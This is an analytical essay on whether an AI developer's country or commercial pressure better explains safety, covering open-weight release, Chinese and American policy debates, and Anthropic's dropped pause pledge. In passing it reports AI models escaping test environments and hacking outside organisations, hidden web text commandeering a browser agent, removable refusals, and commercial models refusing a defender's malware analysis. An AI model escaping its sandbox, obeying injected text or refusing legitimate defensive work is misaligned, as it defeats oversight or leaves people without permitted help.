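# Does an AI Developer's Country Matter for Safety, Compared with Commercial Pressure?

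## What the question means

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are based in the United States or China, with a few in Europe. People disagree about what makes one of these companies safer than another. Some think it depends on the developer's country, including who governs it, what its laws require and what its officials can order. Others think it depends on commercial pressure, and expect a company that must reach customers and investors before its rivals to take much the same risks whether it is based in San Francisco or Beijing.

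In this debate, a developer is a company that trains large general-purpose models. These models are used in both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. "Country" and "safety" are harder to define because each covers several things that don't necessarily go together, and an argument that holds for one of them can fail for another.

### What "country" can mean

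National jurisdiction means the state whose laws, courts and officials can bind a developer, either because the developer is based there or because it sells there. People who talk about "Chinese AI" or "American AI" often conflate five things: where the company is based, where the AI is used, the type of regime, the laws in force and the state's power to give orders.

Even a company's home country can be hard to identify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records the legal seat of the company behind each of 30 widely used agents: 21 in the United States, five in China and four elsewhere. The last group includes Manus, which has Chinese founders but a legal seat in the Cayman Islands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

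Where people use a product is a separate matter, because the users' country can regulate the seller and much of the harm occurs there. Chinese models are common in American software. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) examined why firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting them. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

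Regime type, meaning whether a state is democratic or authoritarian, does not determine which rules a company faces. France and the United States are both democracies, but only France belongs to the European Union and applies its AI Act. China, which is authoritarian, has required companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator since 2023. Laws can also change within months under the same regime, and they can differ within one country, as they do between American states. The most important parts of these laws are the enforceable rules, meaning duties for which an outside authority can check compliance and punish violations.

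A state's power to give a company orders isn't limited to its published laws. Officials can summon managers, block a sale or invoke national security, and they can use funding to put pressure on a company. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, and the developers of models used inside American firms increasingly "answer to Beijing". The committee is arguing for an American alternative to those models, and a subsidy is weaker evidence of control than an order. But a power officials hold in reserve leaves no record, so outsiders will always find it harder to measure than a statute.

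### Four kinds of harm

A safety outcome is the harm that occurs or that people avoid. The kinds of harm differ mainly in who causes them.

Misuse means that an outsider uses a model to harm other people. Over a few days in September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

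Everyday harm to users can happen without an attacker, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages a distressed teenager. The category also includes harm to users whose own agent is easy to trick. For example, Staufer and colleagues describe flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser that let hidden text on a malicious web page act as commands to the agent reading it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. No catastrophic case has happened. Hall reports a small one from the summer of 2026, in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

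Abuse of power differs from misuse in that the people doing the harm already hold authority. Its main form is authoritarian use, in which those in power use AI to watch, censor or coerce people, or to escape accountability. Abuse of power can happen in any country, and company managers can abuse a system just as governments can.

We have no reason to expect one cause to explain all four harms. A government that faces no elections is obviously relevant to abuse of power, but much less relevant to whether a chatbot gives sound advice about medicines. Anyone who claims that country "matters for safety" should say which harm and which of the five senses of country they mean.

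### Why the evidence is mostly about practices

A safety practice is what a developer does to prevent harm, such as testing, safeguards and disclosure. Most of the available evidence concerns practices because researchers can observe them. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 items of information about each of their 30 agents. Eight of the items concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing published for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. These entries measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company may test a product carefully and never publish the results. The researchers also asked the developers to check their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

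Outcomes are much harder to count. The worst ones are rare or have not yet occurred. Victims of cyberattacks often don't disclose them, and investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, particularly if someone has altered and renamed it. An attack that a safeguard prevented leaves nothing to record.

Practices are therefore a stand-in for outcomes, and sometimes a poor one. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's model, it first tried commercial American models. Hall recounts that their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. Counting safeguards would rate the American models as safer, but in this case the safeguards hindered a defender.

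### Commercial pressure and the forms of release

Commercial pressure means the push from revenue, investors and rivals to release sooner or spend less on safety. It exists in China as well as in the United States. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, about 600 times its revenue. Investors paying that price expect very fast growth, but the price alone does not show whether Z.ai has cut its safety work to deliver it.

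The definition leaves out commercial motives that push toward safety. For example, corporate customers ask their suppliers for security certificates. Of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented certificate or similar standard for only five, but no documented safety framework for ten.

Commercial pressure most visibly affects how a developer releases a model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or through an interface for other software, known as an API. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often loosely call such models "open source", though developers seldom publish the training data or code. Some licences restrict commercial use. Other releases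 fall between open and closed. Anthropic, for example, gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. Its staff Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it did so because the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help.

How a model is released determines which safeguards against harmful requests last. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the weights and included in every copy, from system-level safeguards, which are filters on the host's servers that check inputs and outputs. The developer of a closed model controls both and can tighten them after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights, and whoever runs a copy can remove the refusals and decides whether to add filters. The House Homeland Security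 Committee estimates that removing the refusals from Z.ai's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing.

Much of the comparison between companies relies on two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Some frameworks contain a competitor-contingent clause, which loosens a commitment depending on what rivals have released or are doing, and is written evidence of commercial pressure. A system card is the developer's own report on a particular model, published when the model is released, which describes the tests it ran, the model's limits and the safeguards it applied.

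### Three hard cases

The first case is a Chinese open-weight model on American servers. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, for example, its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, without sending anything to Z.ai. The developer is based in China, but the model is used in the United States. American law binds the host, who holds the users' data and chooses the filters, and Chinese officials cannot read the traffic or switch the copy off. The training is still Chinese, and it fixed what the model knows, what it refuses and how it treats subjects that matter to Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that this influence follows the model into every product built on it. Because that claim concerns the weights, a laboratory can test it on a downloaded copy. The separate worry about Chinese access to customers' data applies mainly to customers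 who use Z.ai's own service rather than running the weights themselves.

The senses diverge in another way when an American company sells a model in Europe. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market wherever they are based, so for that product the developer is under both European and American jurisdiction. European regulators can fine the company, but they have much less power over its laboratories, staff and unreleased models, which remain within reach of the US government. The company can respond to a European rule by withholding the product from Europe, making a separate version, or applying the rule everywhere. If it applies the rule everywhere, a European law changes a product that Americans use, and comparing the developer's European and American products would show no effect of jurisdiction even though there had been one.

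The French developer under EU law is, in practice, Mistral AI. French courts and ministries have their usual authority over it, and the European Commission can also bind it, since the Commission supervises general-purpose models directly even though the EU is not a state. France and the United States are both democracies but have different laws, so the contrast between democracy and authoritarianism could not explain a difference in behavior between Mistral and OpenAI. The difference could come from the laws or from Mistral's position in the market. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147. Epoch AI likens a gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

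### What would count as a real effect

Jurisdiction has an effect if the same company, with the same rivals and resources, would behave differently under another state. By the same test, commercial pressure has an effect if the company would behave differently under the same state but with weaker rivals or more patient investors.

Comparing Chinese and American developers doesn't isolate the effect of country, because the two groups differ in much besides their governments. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the United States restricted sales of the most powerful training chips to China in October 2022, and finds that Chinese developers concentrate on models that need less computing power. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add that part of Chinese capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips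 and through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer in that position may publish its weights because it is behind and needs users, and an American company in the same position might do the same.

A comparison that holds resources fixed leaves out part of a country's influence, because states also affect companies through resources, as the chip restrictions show. It isolates the direct effects of laws, officials and the regime, which is what people usually mean when they say that a Chinese or an American developer is safer because of where it comes from. The whole effect of a country, including subsidies and chip shortages, is a broader question, and that effect is likely to be larger.

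Researchers cannot run an experiment on this question, so they must look for situations that come close to one, such as a company that sells in two markets with different rules, or a company before and after a new law. They can learn little about regime type from either, because it seldom changes while a developer and its rivals stay the same. They can also compare companies under one state, since the state alone cannot explain differences between them.

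### The main developers

The table gives eight of the main developers. The countries and most of the forms of release come from Epoch AI's list of models.

| Developer | Country | Ownership | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Private investors, under the control of a non-profit foundation | Closed, with some smaller open-weight models |
| Anthropic | United States | Founders, staff and investors, including Amazon and Google | Closed |
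| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | Alphabet, a listed company | Closed for its leading Gemini models |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Listed company | Mixed: many open-weight models, some closed |
| DeepSeek | China | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Open-weight |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | Venture investors, including Alibaba | Open-weight |
| Z.ai (GLM) | China | Listed company | Open-weight |
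| Mistral AI | France | Founders and investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | Mixed |

Chinese developers tend to release their models' weights and American developers tend to keep theirs closed, but country does not fully determine the choice. Alibaba published the weights of its large Qwen3 model in 2025 but kept the still larger Qwen3-Max closed. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, also Chinese, began with a closed strategy and later released the weights of some of its flagship models. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. Later estimates range from no gap, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported for Moonshot's Kimi K3, to about eight months, which CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4.

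## The argument that democratic or authoritarian origin matters

The argument for regime type is mostly about information. A company or a government can only correct a danger it knows about, and people who think democratic origin matters expect dangers to become known sooner in a democracy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, a free press, independent courts and staff who can speak openly bring dangers to light.
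2. Once a danger is public, the company or the government corrects it.
3. Authoritarian states suppress bad news, including news that their own leaders need.
4. Accidents in authoritarian states are therefore more likely, and they last longer.

This is an argument about accidents, including loss of control, rather than about abuse of power.

### Drexel and Kelley's case

The main statement of this argument as applied to AI is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an essay by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Both were then researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They start from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused and an authoritarian state's mishandling made worse. They conclude that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China".

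Drexel and Kelley argue that Chinese censors keep disasters out of the news, so the public forgets them and businesses feel little pressure to be careful. They call this "disaster amnesia" and connect it with a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

The rest of the argument is that when something goes wrong, a local official who reports it may lose their post, so the news doesn't reach anyone who could act on it. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were later promoted. After the government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002, it spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up. China still took weeks after the first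 recorded COVID case in December 2019 to acknowledge that people could infect one another. By the time it did, on January 20, 2020, seven million people had left Wuhan.

Some of Drexel and Kelley's claims about China have little to do with its regime. They argue that a challenger takes more risks than the country it is trying to overtake, but a democracy that had fallen behind would have the same motive. They also trace Chinese optimism partly to the country's rise from poverty alongside new technology, which could happen under an elected government too. Their argument depends on authoritarianism only where it concerns censorship and the fear of reporting problems to superiors.

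Drexel has maintained this conclusion in two later CNAS reports. He and Caleb Withers described an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he called China's safety culture deficient "despite the government's regulations" and judged it a greater source of risk than weak diplomacy or weak industry forums.

### What came to light in 2026

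Events at American AI companies in 2026 are a good test of whether openness exposes dangers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the break-in. The models had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then investigated its own tests and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, in some cases as early as April.

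The victim of the attack was free to announce it, and Anthropic published a finding that embarrassed the company. But journalists, judges and whistleblowers did not uncover either case. Anthropic itself had missed its escapes for about three months, and even a free press could not have reported them before someone noticed. Detection depends on how closely a developer monitors its tests, a safety practice that a company under any regime could adopt or neglect.

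On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that some companies may be close to automating AI research completely. They feared that capabilities could advance too fast for people to oversee if AI systems designed their own successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

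Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

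Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making models pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also confirmed some of Coxon's claims. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

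These cases strongly support the claim that staff in a democracy can speak out. Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of the field under their own names while still employed in it. Staff can still lose money by speaking out. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity vested, so he gave up any gain from a rise in Anthropic's value. The risks in China are far greater. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that whistleblowers there have "essentially no protections", and recalls that the authorities harassed and detained doctors and journalists who warned about COVID.

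The American staff mostly disclosed their own judgements, though. Coxon did not reveal a hidden accident, and Anthropic had already reported its models' escapes. The public learned how worried the people building these systems were, which is useful but does not establish that a particular system is unsafe.

### What exposure changed

Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the model escapes by pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Anthropic might not have looked for its own escapes if OpenAI's had stayed secret. This is the process that Drexel and Kelley's argument predicts, and it took only weeks. It changed how the companies test models, but not how fast they build them.

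Coxon's resignation had less visible effect on conduct. His post had more than 115 million views within days, but in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic defended what it was already doing. It said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. That may describe a real change, but outsiders can't tell from such a general statement whether Robinson's departure caused it. It's hard to identify a training run or a release that either company altered because someone resigned.

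The employee letter asked for something no single company could grant, and its signatories accepted that a company or country that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety reports that AI leaders have expressed openness to a collective slowdown, which commits them to little until others agree. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed letting the government suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. According to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*, Bernie Sanders backed a ban on developing superintelligent AI. These proposals would bind developers only if they became law. They came in the same months as the letter and the escapes, so the letter's influence on them is unknown.

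Courts and elections work more slowly. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* carried headlines about lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control and midterm results that favoured candidates who back AI regulation. An authoritarian state has no real equivalent of either. If regime type makes a large difference to correction, that difference should appear in the courts and elections, over years rather than weeks.

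The claim that exposure leads to correction therefore holds best for problems a company can fix cheaply and on its own. It is much weaker for the pace of development, where Coxon and the letter's signatories both attribute inaction to the expectation that whoever slows down first will lose. Commercial pressure and rivalry between states create that expectation, and they did so in 2026 in a country with a free press and staff who were speaking openly.

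### Bad news and the safety record in China

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has set out to investigate Drexel and Kelley's claim that the danger is most severe in China. In an interview published by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports his research, Ding explains why people expect accidents there. Researchers associate good management of dangerous technologies with democratic institutions, a free press and an active civil society, and China lacks these. It is also a developing country, where technology may outpace regulation. The usual examples are Chernobyl, in the authoritarian Soviet Union, and the Bhopal chemical disaster, in India, a developing country.

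India is a democracy, so Bhopal points to poverty and weak regulation rather than authoritarian rule. China's record doesn't fit the expectation well either. Ding finds that China has "achieved a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world in these fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

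Aviation safety depends on pilots and technicians reporting small failures before they become large ones. The United States encourages this by protecting people who report. In China, fear of punishment kept people silent, as Drexel and Kelley would predict. According to Ding's early interviews, the authorities responded by punishing silence more heavily than before. China reached a rigorous standard of reporting without a free press or protected whistleblowers.

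Ding also questions whether public exposure is always the best way to improve safety. International associations of airlines and nuclear operators collect data on incidents and compare their members in private. A badly run plant will submit its figures if only its peers see them, but may refuse if they will be made public. Ding finds that private shaming seems to work better than public shaming in these industries. The companies have a strong reason to take part, because one airline's crash damages the reputation of every airline.

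AI companies may not develop the same habits. A plane crash is hard to hide and easy to recognise, but, as Ding notes, people have no concrete picture of an AI accident. Nuclear operators founded their world association only after Chernobyl. In the HIV and SARS cases, the harm built up gradually and the people who saw it first had reasons to keep quiet, which may also be true of AI accidents. A model that escaped from a Chinese developer's test and did little damage would be much easier to conceal than a crashed airliner.

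Suppression in China is therefore a real tendency, but the state has overcome it in some industries when it decided to. Drexel and Kelley's argument does more to explain why an accident lasts longer than to explain why it happens. The chance of an accident also depends on how capable the models are, and Drexel and Kelley accept that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in AI. Counting known incidents won't settle the matter, because a country that discloses more will appear to have more accidents.

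### SARS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The SARS cover-up by China's authoritarian government can be compared with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a disaster caused by commercial pressure in a democracy. According to Drexel and Kelley, the Chinese government concealed SARS for about four months, during an outbreak that infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

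The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In its 2020 final report, it found that Boeing was under financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and made great efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it left this software out of the pilots' manual. The committee described a culture of concealment towards the regulator, airlines and pilots. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

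American regulators grounded the plane four and a half months after the first crash, about as long as the SARS cover-up lasted. A free press did not stop the company from withholding what it knew, or the regulator from tolerating the danger. The two countries differed more in what they did afterwards. Congress obtained and published internal messages, the plane stayed grounded for 20 months, and lawmakers changed the rules for approving new aircraft. China also made reforms after SARS, but officials hid bad news again in 2020.

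SARS and the 737 MAX cannot show which kind of country has more accidents. People remember these cases because things went wrong. A fair comparison would also include outbreaks that Chinese officials reported promptly, aircraft that American companies delayed for safety reasons, and disasters that governments hid successfully, which nobody can count. The 737 MAX shows both how a company can create a danger and how a state responds to it, but SARS shows only the state's response because it did not begin as a company's product.

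The analogy with AI has a further weakness. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes. After a crash, regulators, engineers and passengers' families can still demand changes, but people might not be able to after a serious loss of control over AI. If the first such accident were very large, a country's ability to investigate it would matter much less than its ability to act on early warnings, and neither case is encouraging about how well countries do the latter.

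### The argument from control

China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the United States. People who expect an authoritarian state to be safer can point to decisions like this one. Their argument mirrors the case for democracy:

1. A ruling party that prizes control has its own reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls.
2. It can order a halt without waiting for a legislature, a court or shareholders.
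3. It is therefore more likely to stop a dangerous project in time.

Authoritarian leaders plausibly have a motive to prevent an AI catastrophe. On July 16, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks, according to the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. But that article attributes the motive to governments in general, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. Elected leaders would also lose control of a runaway system. The argument favours authoritarian states only if their leaders fear this more or act on the fear sooner.

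Nuclear energy provides some evidence that an authoritarian government can order a halt quickly. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, China suspended approval of new nuclear projects and promised full safety checks on its existing reactors, as Li described at the time in *China urged to take technological risk more seriously*. The suspension was to last until the government published a new safety plan, which observers expected within the year. Germany, a democracy, moved at least as fast and took its oldest reactors off the grid the same month. Both governments were responding to a widely televised foreign disaster, and China's decision on the 737 MAX also concerned a foreign manufacturer's product. Halting a leading domestic company because of a private warning would be harder, and the warning would first have to reach someone with the power to act. If Drexel and Kelley are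 right about suppression, the leaders best able to stop a project quickly may be among the last to hear such a warning.

Critics also doubt that the kind of control Beijing wants would prevent accidents. Drexel and Kelley say that much of China's AI legislation aims to keep companies subservient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, warns that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from its own. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre may count as politically safe even if it helps users write malicious code. A developer can work on preventing both political speech and loss of control, but work on one does little to achieve the other.

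Where few people can block a leader's decision, a cautious leader can stop a project quickly, but a reckless one can push it forward just as quickly. China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley's most extreme example of official haste is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to force rapid industrialisation, during which an estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. The comparison is far out of proportion to AI policy today, but the point about power is sound. Elected governments can also press for speed, and Huamani notes that the Trump administration is keen to win the race with China, although American courts, states and opposition politicians have more ways to resist.

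Concentrated power is therefore a reason to expect greater extremes from an authoritarian state, but not consistently safer behaviour. How safely the state acts depends largely on what its leaders believe about AI and on who can tell them they are wrong.

### The safety debate inside China

In 2023, Drexel and Kelley thought that few people in China were warning about AI and that those who were seemed peripheral. Kelley wondered whether official support for international standards was "all for show". That picture is now out of date. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement.

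According to an expert interviewed by the China Media Project, Chinese leaders had treated AI mainly as a problem of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the internet regulator, but came to see it as a matter of national power. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major meeting of the Communist Party's leadership, called for a system to supervise AI safety, though what the system would look like remained open. The expert considered the plenum's document the first at such a high level to mention AI safety as a question of public safety rather than of content.

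China's advocates for AI safety now include well-connected insiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined CnAISDA, a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Carnegie Endowment accepts their claim to government support but says the exact relationship is unclear. It thinks a speech by Xi may show the group's influence. It judges that Beijing backs the network mainly to gain a part in global discussions, and that the will to deal with catastrophic risks may be limited in China, "as elsewhere".

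Some Chinese experts criticise Washington. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Brian Tse, who heads the safety organisation Concordia AI, rejects the American belief that China doesn't care about AI safety and argues that this belief gives cover to a reckless race. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for an attack. It argues that cooperation on safety would serve both China and the United States. Both positions suit the Chinese government, which would like fewer American restrictions, and this is a reason to look for evidence beyond statements addressed to foreigners.

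There is some evidence of concern about AI safety in China. Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that many groups there are developing their own safety tests, including ways to tell whether a model can lie to its users. Chinese readers also follow Western warnings about AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* counted more than 20 Chinese articles each on "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of powerful AI. It estimates that total readership for the two was probably over a million. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, 35 percent of respondents supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed it. The respondents do not stand for the whole country, but this level of support does not suggest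 the boundless optimism that Drexel and Kelley described.

It is harder to judge how much people in China can argue about this. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews years of comments by three prominent scientists and finds them broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, as though the scientists had never had to defend them in a hard debate. The best-known advocates of safety are also senior figures whom the government already listened to. Their prominence shows that safety has become an acceptable subject in Beijing, but not that a junior researcher at DeepSeek or Alibaba could publicly accuse the company of recklessness, as Coxon did with Anthropic, and have a current manager agree.

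## How commercial pressure affects release decisions

Jacob Coxon and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said AI development is fast because each company expects a rival to move faster if it slows down. A short calculation shows how that expectation can lead a company to release a model before it finishes testing, even when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

### When waiting pays

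Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell and several weeks of safety tests still to run. The tests would let it find and fix faults, but customers may go elsewhere in the meantime. If the company cares only about money, it gains by waiting only if

s × Δp × L > c × t

On the left, L is the harm in dollars if things go wrong, Δp is how much the remaining tests would reduce the chance of that harm, and s is the share of the harm the company would bear itself through fines, lawsuits and lost business. On the right, c is the weekly cost of delay and t is the number of weeks.

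As a hypothetical example, suppose a model could cause $100 billion in harm, and eight more weeks of testing would cut the probability of that harm by half a percentage point. The company would bear 10 percent of the harm, and each week of delay would cost it $20 million. Waiting would save society $500 million on average, but the company would save only $50 million and lose $160 million, so it releases the model. It would wait only if it bore more than 32 percent of the harm, because 32 percent of $500 million is $160 million.

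Delaying a model's release could plausibly cost a developer $20 million a week. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026, or about $515 million a week, according to Liu Xiaojie's article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). If a new model would raise that revenue by 4 percent, each week of delay costs OpenAI about $20 million.

A developer's country matters mainly because it affects the share of the harm that the company bears. That share is larger if courts award full damages or regulators impose large fines. If the company bore 40 percent of the harm, it would save $200 million by waiting, so it would finish its tests. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so its share shrinks as the harm grows beyond its assets, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to sue.

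Competition raises c, the weekly cost of delay. If no other company had a comparable model, most customers would still be there after eight weeks. At $5 million a week, the delay would cost $40 million, and the company would wait without any change in the law. A law can also reduce c by making competitors wait equally long, but only if it applies to them.

A company's caution prevents less harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, because attackers can use that one instead. Developers call the harm that their own model would add its marginal risk. The idea is sound, but it also gives a company that wants to release its model a convenient argument for doing so.

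No company knows L or Δp precisely, and the people who run these companies care about things besides money, but the calculation still helps interpret the evidence. It suggests that a company under strong commercial pressure will be reluctant to promise delays whose cost it can't predict, and that any delays it accepts will come when the danger is obvious or the cost is low.

### The retreat from pause pledges

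A company that pledges to pause promises to stop once a model is dangerous enough, whatever the delay costs. Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework, made the best-known pledge in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

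Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the ambitious set in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected these consequences, though it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

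Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, so the case for asking other companies or governments to act was weak. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for the research centre GovAI, gives another reason: reaching a threshold under the old policy would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

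Anthropic also blamed national politics, citing "an anti-regulatory political climate" and slow government action, especially at the federal level. Commercial pressure and jurisdiction are hard to separate here. A pause could hurt Anthropic commercially because no enforceable rule required its rivals to pause too.

How much the old pledge constrained the company is debatable. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. One person who replied to his post on the forum LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy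 bound the company. If staff believed that, the pledge may have influenced their decisions despite the footnote.

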